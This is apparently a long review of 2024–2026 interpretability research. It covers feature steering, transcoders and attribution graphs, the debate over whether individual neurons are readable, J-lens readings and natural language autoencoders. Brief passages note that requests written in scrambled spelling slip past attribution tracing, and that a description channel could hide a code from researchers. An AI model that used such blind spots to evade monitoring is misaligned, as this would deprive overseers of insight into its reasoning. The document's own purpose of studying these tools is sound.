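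When Templeton and colleagues clamped the code-error entry at three times its highest observed value, the model produced an invented error message after a correct program. When they clamped it at a large negative value, the model responded to a program containing a real mistake with the result the program would have given without it. Another entry was active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. When they clamped this entry at five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and described the function as returning the sum. In the best-known case, clamping the Golden Gate Bridge entry at ten times its maximum led the model to describe itself as the bridge.

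In each case, the effect matched a label the researchers had derived only from texts on which the entry was active. This is good evidence that the later layers respond to the direction as the label suggests. But ordinary text never produces such large values, and an entry's effect at ten times its maximum may be very different from its effect at normal strength.

Ablation is closer to normal operation because it only removes what is already there. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the prompt *Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is*, which it correctly continues with *Sacramento*. They set each active entry to zero in turn and measured how much this favoured *Albany*, the next most likely capital, over *Sacramento*. The five entries with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team,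 although the prompt mentions neither California nor Los Angeles.

The Lakers entry ranked 70th in activation across the prompt and the California entry ranked 97th, so looking only at the most active entries would have missed both. When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers entries still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles entries no longer did. This shows that the model uses these entries, at least for this question. Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts the important entries reflected only the input or the output, with no interesting intermediate steps.

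### From a list of entries to a chain of steps

Ablation shows which entries matter for an answer, but not how one leads to another. A sparse autoencoder describes only a single slice, and the neurons between slices apply nonlinear functions that make it hard to determine how much an earlier entry contributes to a later one.

A transcoder gets around this by replacing the neurons. It has an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity penalty, like a sparse autoencoder, but it reads what goes into a feed-forward block and learns to produce what comes out. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extend this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which an entry reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and all later ones. If a(k) is the list of entry activations at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) is the matrix that carries them to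 layer ℓ, then the transcoder's estimate of what layer ℓ's feed-forward block would have produced is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Ameisen and colleagues also replace ReLU with a function that leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the two active entries in the earlier example would have kept their full values of 3 and 2.

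The cross-layer design produces shorter explanations. In a test prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path of entries that were all for Copenhagen. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed these steps into layer 1. But if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" gradually over many layers, the shorter explanation is easier to read but less accurate.

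Replacing all the neurons is a severe test of how much the entries capture. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million entries. With its neurons replaced, the model still ranked the same token first in 50% of cases. The sample excluded easy tokens by including only those that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million entries, with an average of 235 active per token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

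A model that agrees with the original half the time isn't a safe basis for explaining it, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the model separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error node, which restores what the transcoder missed. They also hold the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the input to each entry becomes a sum of contributions from earlier entries, the tokens and the error nodes.

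Suppose an entry for "Texas" has an activation of 2 and connects, with a weight of 0.4, to an entry that promotes the word *Austin*. It contributes 0.8 to that entry. If another entry contributes 0.5 and an error node 0.3, the total is 1.6, and "Texas" accounts for half of it. All the contributions together form an attribution graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A pruning algorithm keeps the ones that matter most for the output. It typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth.

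### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was *Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is*, which the model completes with *Austin*. A person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital. The model might derive the answer in the same two steps, or it might have memorised it from a similar sentence in its training data.

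Lindsey and colleagues looked at the texts on which each important entry was active, labelled the entries, and grouped those with similar roles by hand, because single entries are often narrower than the concept of interest. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found no single entry that was active on all twelve of the prompts they had written for Haiku to complete with *during*. In the simplified graph, the "Dallas" group activates the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group activates a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. "Texas" and this last group both activate a group that promotes *Austin*. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the direct route and the one through "Texas" at once.

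The account so far describes the replacement model. To test it on Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues set each group to a negative multiple of its usual activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and the group for *Austin* but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

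For the most direct test, Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt with *Oakland* in place of *Dallas* and noted which entries stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas entries and activated the California ones, and the model answered *Sacramento*. This result is hard to explain if the model doesn't use the Texas entries. Similar swaps worked with some places that aren't US states, but the researchers had to activate the new entries more strongly.

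The same method can locate a concept before any related word has appeared. Given the line *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*, Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in *rabbit*. Entries for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these entries and activated one for "green", the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. They found such planned words in about half the poems they investigated.

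These checks are less strict than they may appear. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which strengthens the checks. But they usually changed several entries at once, and they tried a range of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Their method of intervening also guarantees that some changes in the earlier layers will agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in what the model writes. Ameisen and colleagues compared the replacement model with the original more systematically and found that a change had reasonably similar effects in the two models one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

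The labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked each entry on all 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100 and found many mistakes in labels they had based on example texts. They had taken one entry to mean that a sum ends in 5, but it was active only when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9. There is no such complete check for "Texas" or "sadness", and labels for those are probably no more accurate.

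### How often a graph explains anything

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as successes, but say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate is informal and comes from the people who built the tool and know it best. It also applies to a 2024 model, which is much less capable than the leading models of 2026.

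Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that lets others produce attribution graphs for models with public parameters. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since worked together on replications and extensions.

Some of the failures are due to error nodes, which have no label and no inputs, so a path that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. They couldn't trace the refusal back to the request, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text of that kind. This is a problem for using the method for safety, since people who want to get round a model's safeguards have good reason to write in unusual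 ways.

Other failures follow from holding the attention patterns fixed. A graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the attention heads selected that word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions *Aunt Sally* and later breaks off after *Aunt*. The graph shows that the model produces *Sally* because *Sally* occurred earlier, but it doesn't show that the heads attended to *Sally* because it had followed *Aunt* before. They report many prompts on which this problem makes the graphs "essentially useless".

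The limitation matters more for grammar than for concepts. For *A report about the Impressionists has*, an attribution graph could show an entry for a singular subject and trace it back to *report*. It couldn't show how the attention heads gave more weight to *report* than to *Impressionists*. If the model uses anything like a dependency tree, that step is one of the places it would most likely use it.

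## The view that a model's own neurons can be read directly

Researchers who use dictionaries and transcoders study a model through a second network, which introduces errors of its own. This is why attribution graphs need error nodes. In 2026 several groups argued that the second network is unnecessary. In their view, most neurons in recent language models have meanings that people can recognise, and researchers gave up on them too early.

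### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Neurons are attractive to study because they are the model's own parts, researchers can examine them without training anything, and ablating one tests the model itself rather than an approximation of it. But *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) lists faults that led researchers to turn away from them. A neuron could mix several meanings, lists of neurons for a concept came without a stated threshold, and interpretations from one study didn't carry over to the next.

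The most serious problem for this view was that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. In the standard example, a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022 on Anthropic's interpretability site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, studied this mixing in networks small enough to understand fully. If the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, then which concepts share a neuron is largely accidental, and studying the neuron for longer won't reveal a single meaning.

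In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

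### One meaning with offshoots

Cammarata now rejects the view he helped to establish as a co-author of the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. These cases are better evidence for a V-shape detector than the cat and the car are, because there would be no reason to expect a neuron for cats and cars to respond to a pool table.

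The new label may still be incomplete. Head Topics reports that on 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. If a cat's face activates the neuron more than an equally sharp V drawn on paper, "V shape" leaves out part of what the neuron responds to.

Cammarata's main example from language models is a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is small, but the first and last meanings have nothing in common, so someone who examined only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic. He calls this kind of growth recursive generalization and reports seeing it everywhere he has watched neurons develop during training.

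Sometimes a neuron seems to respond to a mixture of unrelated things because the observer has missed what they share. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on strings in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. He found "pr" words when he decoded the strings, and he also found "pr" when he translated the Bengali.

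Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron, while recursive generalization predicts that its neurons will cover broader but still sensible categories. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. For example, a small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger version has a neuron for each kind.

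He had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, which he now attributes to the architecture. He added later improvements designed to help deep layers learn, kept the network's size and training data the same, and then judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. This is good evidence that superposition didn't make the original neurons hard to interpret. It's weaker evidence about language models, because InceptionV1 only has to sort images into about a thousand categories, and superposition is most likely where concepts far outnumber neurons.

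Cammarata also argues that if a network stored concepts in superposition, later neurons would have to read each concept back out of the combination that holds it. The 2020 paper presented one such case, a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no other published candidate. But few people were looking for one, because most of the field had by then turned from neurons to dictionaries.

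His account still has trouble explaining some of the old examples. One neuron in the one-layer language model responded to both academic citations and Korean text, for example, and it's hard to see a chain of small steps that joins the two. Superposition could be absent from image models but occur in language models, or it could occur in small language models and be rarer in larger ones.

### What the 90% counts

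Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, but calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. His employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

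The percentages depend on whether weaker activations are counted. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines, and a Donald Trump neuron that also responds, more weakly, to his associates and MAGA hats. His tools could also make a neuron seem more mixed than it was. Because they used only the preceding text, they gave the Titanic neuron several unrelated functions when it was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of cases weren't arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small.

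Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he considers the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The "iy" neuron illustrates the disagreement. Cammarata can count it as having one function with offshoots because he knows how the meanings came to share a neuron, while someone who sees only the texts that activate it would count a string of letters and a phrase about home repairs separately.

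Cammarata concedes that the exact figure depends on what one counts as one thing, but replies that the reason meanings share a neuron matters much more. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to understand how networks learn, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the neuron as a sign that "iy" is present, since the neuron also responds to "do it yourself". Another risk is that a person who looks hard enough can find a link between almost any two topics. One could test for this by showing judges pairs of meanings, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons, and asking which pairs belong together. If the judges did no better than chance, the observer would be supplying the links.

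Counting poles separately also makes neurons look cleaner. In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons hold three features, a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's positive pole responds only to a, and its negative pole responds to both b and c. The second neuron's positive pole responds only to b, and its negative pole only to c. Three of the four poles respond to a single feature, although both neurons are polysemantic and the features overlap by construction. A high share of clean poles is therefore compatible with superposition.

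The 90% figure and the 1.7% figure from 2023 don't measure the same thing, as thezvi points out, although much of the excitement in October came from comparing them. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Cammarata has now re-examined it, and Hindustan Times reports that he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons to have one main meaning.

| Model | What Cammarata counted | Standard | Share that met it |
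|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons | Most generous measure of an automated project | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 randomly chosen neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

The first two rows describe the same network, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% can't come from better models. Chance can't explain it either, since a random sample of 500 should come within about four points of the true share. That leaves better tools and a looser standard, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. The step from 70% to 90% is also uncertain, because both the model and the unit being counted change. If 90% of poles had one job and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

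One observer quoted by thezvi said that OpenAI staff who don't work on interpretability were celebrating the essay, while interpretability researchers called it "fine".

### Predicting a neuron from its description

A companion study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judgements about what counts as one meaning. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and the model runs only a few of them for each token.

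They first tested whether weak activations matter. In each run of the model, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the activations of expert neurons, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss were 2, a typical p would be 13.5%, and a 2.9% rise in the loss would lower it to 12.8%.

This supports Cammarata's habit of concentrating on strong activations, since the model evidently depends on those much more. But the loss is an average over many easy tokens, so a small rise could hide a serious failure on a few difficult ones. The result also doesn't show whether the strong activations have recognisable meanings. In a model with as many neurons as Qwen3-32B, the remaining 7.8% would still be about 128,000 activations at each token. A mixture-of-experts model runs fewer neurons, so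 fewer activations would remain, but probably still thousands. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku needed only 235 active entries on average, though with a larger error.

To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons had driven each one and how it had affected later neurons. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. For example, one neuron's main mode is for Colorado, but it also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The tornado mode could be described as an offshoot, since the two words look alike, or equally as a second meaning. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

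In Tigges and colleagues' method, two unrelated topics can belong to the same mode if the same earlier neurons detect them and the same later neurons respond. The method therefore doesn't count meanings in the ordinary sense. They chose this deliberately, and treat any resemblance between the texts as secondary.

They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each. A judge model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage of text, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy test because most random passages have nothing to do with the sea, so a vague description such as "ships" would do nearly as well for the Titanic neuron as an exact one. Passages about other ships, such as the Lusitania, would be a harder test. A description can also succeed by listing two unrelated topics, so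 the 95% is evidence that neurons are predictable, but not that each has one meaning.

The simulation test is a harder test of a description. A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token, in passages where the neuron was strongly active. Tigges and colleagues then measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these estimates could repair. The estimates repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable. For example, if ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be repaired, repairing 73% of the 0.008 would lower the loss by about 0.006 and leave about 0.004 of the damage.

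So the descriptions capture much of what the later layers need from a neuron when it is strongly active. The test doesn't cover weak activations, and it examines each neuron separately. Small errors in thousands of simulated neurons could add up. This happened when Ameisen and colleagues replaced every neuron in a research model with a transcoder, and the model's most likely token stayed the same only half the time.

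Agents also wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is hard to do with a description that only summarises old examples, so success shows that the description identifies something that drives the neuron, though perhaps not everything that does.

These tests alone don't show that neurons are special. Any direction in the space of neuron activations, even a random one, might have few modes and a description that predicts it fairly well. The study therefore includes random directions as baselines. If neurons do much better than random directions, the model's own axes have a meaning that the researchers didn't put there. If they do about equally well, the results are due to the agents that write the descriptions. The abstract doesn't give the result of this comparison, although the case for neurons depends on it more than on the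 95%.

### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The work was done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that did the most to popularise dictionaries. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron contributes to the output when it fires, whereas most earlier studies had described a neuron by the texts that make it fire.

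One neuron in layer 28 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both prompts, it raises the score of *John*. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks clearly polysemantic, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

The John neuron has an effect only when its activation is negative, so it subtracts its fixed output weights from the residual stream instead of adding them. Interpreting those weights without checking the activation's sign would give the wrong answer, which is a practical reason to treat positive and negative activations separately.

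In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They measured a neuron's contributions, whereas the older complaint was that one neuron fires on unrelated inputs, as the John neuron does. To identify those contributions, they relied on the J-lens, a method that translates activations into vocabulary entries, so they could easily miss a concept that has no word of its own. The word *John* refers to both the Gospel's author and a piece of software. If a concept has to be a unit of information and not just a spelling, as Barez and colleagues require, then the John neuron has one output but does not represent one concept.

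Shone and Dunlap address two further objections to neurons. When they moved the outputs of neurons to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This suggests that neurons in different layers can be compared, even though other researchers had reported that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap agree with earlier findings that facts are spread over many neurons, since they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still read a fact that no single neuron holds.

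### Neurons that decide a verb

Neurons with readable meanings might still be a poor way to explain behaviour if each answer involved hundreds of thousands of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on grammar in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as *The secretaries near the cars* and measured how much it favoured *have* over *has*.

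To find the neurons responsible, Arora and colleagues compared each text with a version whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse. A neuron's score is the change in its activation between the two texts, multiplied by an estimate of how much the preference changes per unit of activation. If the activation rises from 0.5 to 2 and the estimate is 0.2, the score is 0.3. The neurons with the highest scores form the circuit. The estimate comes from a simplified version of the model in which every nonlinear step behaves linearly around the given text, but they tested the circuits on the original model.

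For the test, they fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation. If m is the preference for the correct verb, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the whole model − m with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that all of them are fixed at their averages. If m is 3 for the whole model, 0 with no neurons and 2.9 with only the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.97. They then did the opposite, fixing the circuit and leaving the other neurons alone. If m fell to 0.1, the same formula would give 0.03, which would mean that the other neurons could do very little without the circuit.

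About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons, or around one in 2,300, were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. This circuit is about as small as the ones Arora and colleagues built from the entries of sparse autoencoders, and it has no error nodes.

Earlier comparisons favoured dictionaries partly because of which values they treated as neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that those studies used the coordinates of the vector that a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, not the neurons' own values inside the block. These coordinates, like those of the residual stream itself, have no special meaning. Circuits built from the neurons' own values were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates.

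A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, since 200 neurons could control a verb without any of them having a clear meaning. Arora and colleagues found better evidence of meaning with the Dallas prompt, where their results in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct were similar to those of Lindsey and colleagues in Claude. Small sets of neurons carried the separate steps, such as the one from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. So the intermediate step through Texas doesn't seem to be an artefact of the transcoder.

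The grammar result is narrower. The sentences follow four templates, with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs for each, so the same neurons may not control agreement in ordinary prose. The circuits also contain only neurons, which leaves out the attention heads that bring the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The scoring method holds attention patterns fixed, as attribution graphs do.

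### Getting the same reading twice

By late November 2026 no group outside Goodfire appears to have repeated the audit of Qwen3-32B. The studies by Arora and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap independently support using neurons, but they covered other models and questions, so they can't confirm the 90% figure. More people can now check individual neurons. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced a release on 9 November that covers 8.6 million neurons in nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its users. These explanations don't count as a replication unless someone tests their accuracy.

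Wilam takes no side between neurons and learned features. He has worked on the other two faults in his list, the missing thresholds and the readings that didn't transfer. To find which neurons respond to a "for" loop in Python code, he generates one set of prompts with such loops and another in which the word "for" appears in another role, such as in a comment. He subtracts a neuron's average activation on the second set from its average on the first, then divides the difference by the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and the spread is 0.5, the reading is 2. He then repeats the process with newly generated prompts to see how much of the reading was due to the particular prompts.

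Wilam applied this to 188 elements of Python in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for writing code. Neurons behave differently at different positions in a text, so he measured the usual spread separately for each kind of position. When he used broader kinds of position, the method picked out different neurons.

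## The view that activations can be translated into words

Dictionaries and neurons both leave the researcher with a long list of units to label. Other methods avoid this by turning a whole activation into text, either a ranking of words from the model's vocabulary or a few sentences of English. One argument for these methods is that the model's last step already turns activations into words.

### The logit lens

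The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies a model's last step, which gives every vocabulary entry a score, to a slice from an earlier layer. If W is the matrix of vocabulary vectors (one for each entry) and norm is the rescaling that normally comes before it, then

logit lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, a post from 2023, used this method on the prompt *The capital of Germany is*. At the last word, the readings changed as follows:

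| Layer (the last is 31) | What the lens shows |
|---|---|
| First block | *nt*, as in *isn't* |
| 11 | *Metropol* and *град*, words for "city" in other languages |
| 14 | Relevant words in English |
| 19 | "Capital" and "Germany" begin to give way to *Berlin* |
| 20 to 24 | *Berlin* rises from below 1% to 96% |
| 24 to 31 | *Berlin* loses some probability to continuations such as *the*, *home* and *located* |

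The post also tested whether these readings can help identify where to intervene. Adding attention activations from the text *Croissant, Cheese, Baguette* at layer 14 made the model name Paris as the capital of Germany. One layer earlier, the same addition produced only "the most popular city in the world". The test used a single prompt, and the author chose the strength of the addition by trial and error, but the result suggests that the lens had identified a layer that matters for the model's answer.

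### Why early layers read badly

Most of the readings in the earliest layers make no sense. The matrix W fits the last layer, and the logit lens assumes that every other layer represents things in the same way. Suppose a slice has two numbers, and the vocabulary vectors are (1, 0) for *Berlin* and (0, 1) for *nt*. An early layer might store "Berlin" in the second number, and later layers might move it to the first. If the early slice is (0, 2), the logit lens gives *Berlin* a score of 0 and *nt* a score of 2, even though later layers will change the slice to (2, 0) and the model will answer *Berlin*.

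The tuned lens deals with this by learning a linear map for each layer that corrects the slice before W is applied. Training adjusts the map until the lens's prediction matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes early layers readable, but if a slice represents Texas and the model usually goes on to say *Austin*, the map can learn to turn Texas into *Austin*. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead to the answer, which hides the intermediate steps a researcher most wants to see.

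### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, replaced the learned map with one they could calculate from the model itself. If you change one number in a slice very slightly, every number in the final vector changes a little in response. The Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. On a single prompt, it mixes what an activation generally leads the model to say with what it happens to do in that context. To isolate the general part, they averaged the Jacobian over a thousand prompts:

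J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here t is the position of the slice and t′ is the same position or any later one, so the average includes words the model might say much later. The J-lens is then

J-lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

In the two-number example, J has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). It turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), and the reading becomes *Berlin*. The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers but differ in earlier ones, where the J-lens still gives readable words. The J-lens also fails in roughly the first third of the model, either because those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or because the method doesn't detect what is there.

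In the middle layers, the J-lens often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt *The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is*, the readings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 included *spider*. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top reading from Claude Opus 4.5 was 21, then 42, then 49, the order in which a person would calculate them.

### The J-space and what lies outside it

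Each vocabulary entry has its own direction at each layer, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so combining enough of them could reproduce almost any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance. For vectors that stand for a single concept, the median is 6–7%. The J-lens therefore describes far less of what is in the model than a sparse autoencoder does, but Gurnee and colleagues claim that this small part is mostly responsible for the model's ability to report on a concept or reason with it.

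Their main evidence comes from swaps. They measured how much of an activation lay along *spider* and how much along *ant*, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues defined J-lens vectors by their effect on the output, so one might object that these vectors are bound to affect it. They therefore also built a direction for each unspoken step without using the lens. To get the direction for China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China in different ways and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which held 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. They swapped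 each part separately on 90 prompts.

| What they swapped | Predicted answer came first |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The part of the direction inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that the remainder has most of its effect by changing the J-space later in the model. The results are weaker when the same swap has to work for many questions. Swapping one country, month, animal or number for another gave the right answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, and worked worst for numbers.

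A word in the readings can also be irrelevant to what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped *Spanish* for *French* in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. *Spanish* appeared in the readings during both tasks, but the model relied on it only to name the author.

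Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Scores for multiple-choice questions, sentiment and finding answers in a text barely changed, so much of what a model does happens outside the J-space. Some of what the lens misses may be concepts that take several tokens to write, because the basic J-lens has no vectors for them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a method for reading such concepts.

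### From an activation to a paragraph and back

Even with longer names, a lens returns a list of words, and the researcher has to work out how they are related. *Hiding* and *tool* could mean that the model is hiding a tool's output or that it has detected someone else doing so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), also from Anthropic, trained models to write descriptions instead.

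A natural language autoencoder has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted where a word's embedding would normally go. It then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor is another copy of the model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It must reproduce the original activation from the description alone.

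Neither copy can do this at first. For a warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote summaries of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. Reinforcement learning followed. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation h, the reconstructor turns each description back into a vector ĥ, and the reward for that description is

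reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Training makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. All activations have length 1, so if the cosine of the angle between an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ is 0.9, the squared error is 0.2. If the average squared distance between activations and their mean is 0.8, the description explains 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75% of the variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raised this share from 30–40% after the warm start to 60–80% by the end of training.

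The reward does not measure whether the descriptions are readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The final method penalizes descriptions that drift too far from the style of the warm start. To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

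Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether another model could recover known facts from the descriptions alone. Scores improved with training for all three Claude models they studied, but some gains were small. On classification questions, the Opus 4.6 version rose from 83% to 86%, so most of its accuracy was already there after the warm start. They point out that a model that saw the original text would probably do well on all these tests, and they use the scores only to compare autoencoders with each other.

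### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The method has been most useful for suggesting what to investigate. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the model began writing in it, and in one case before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

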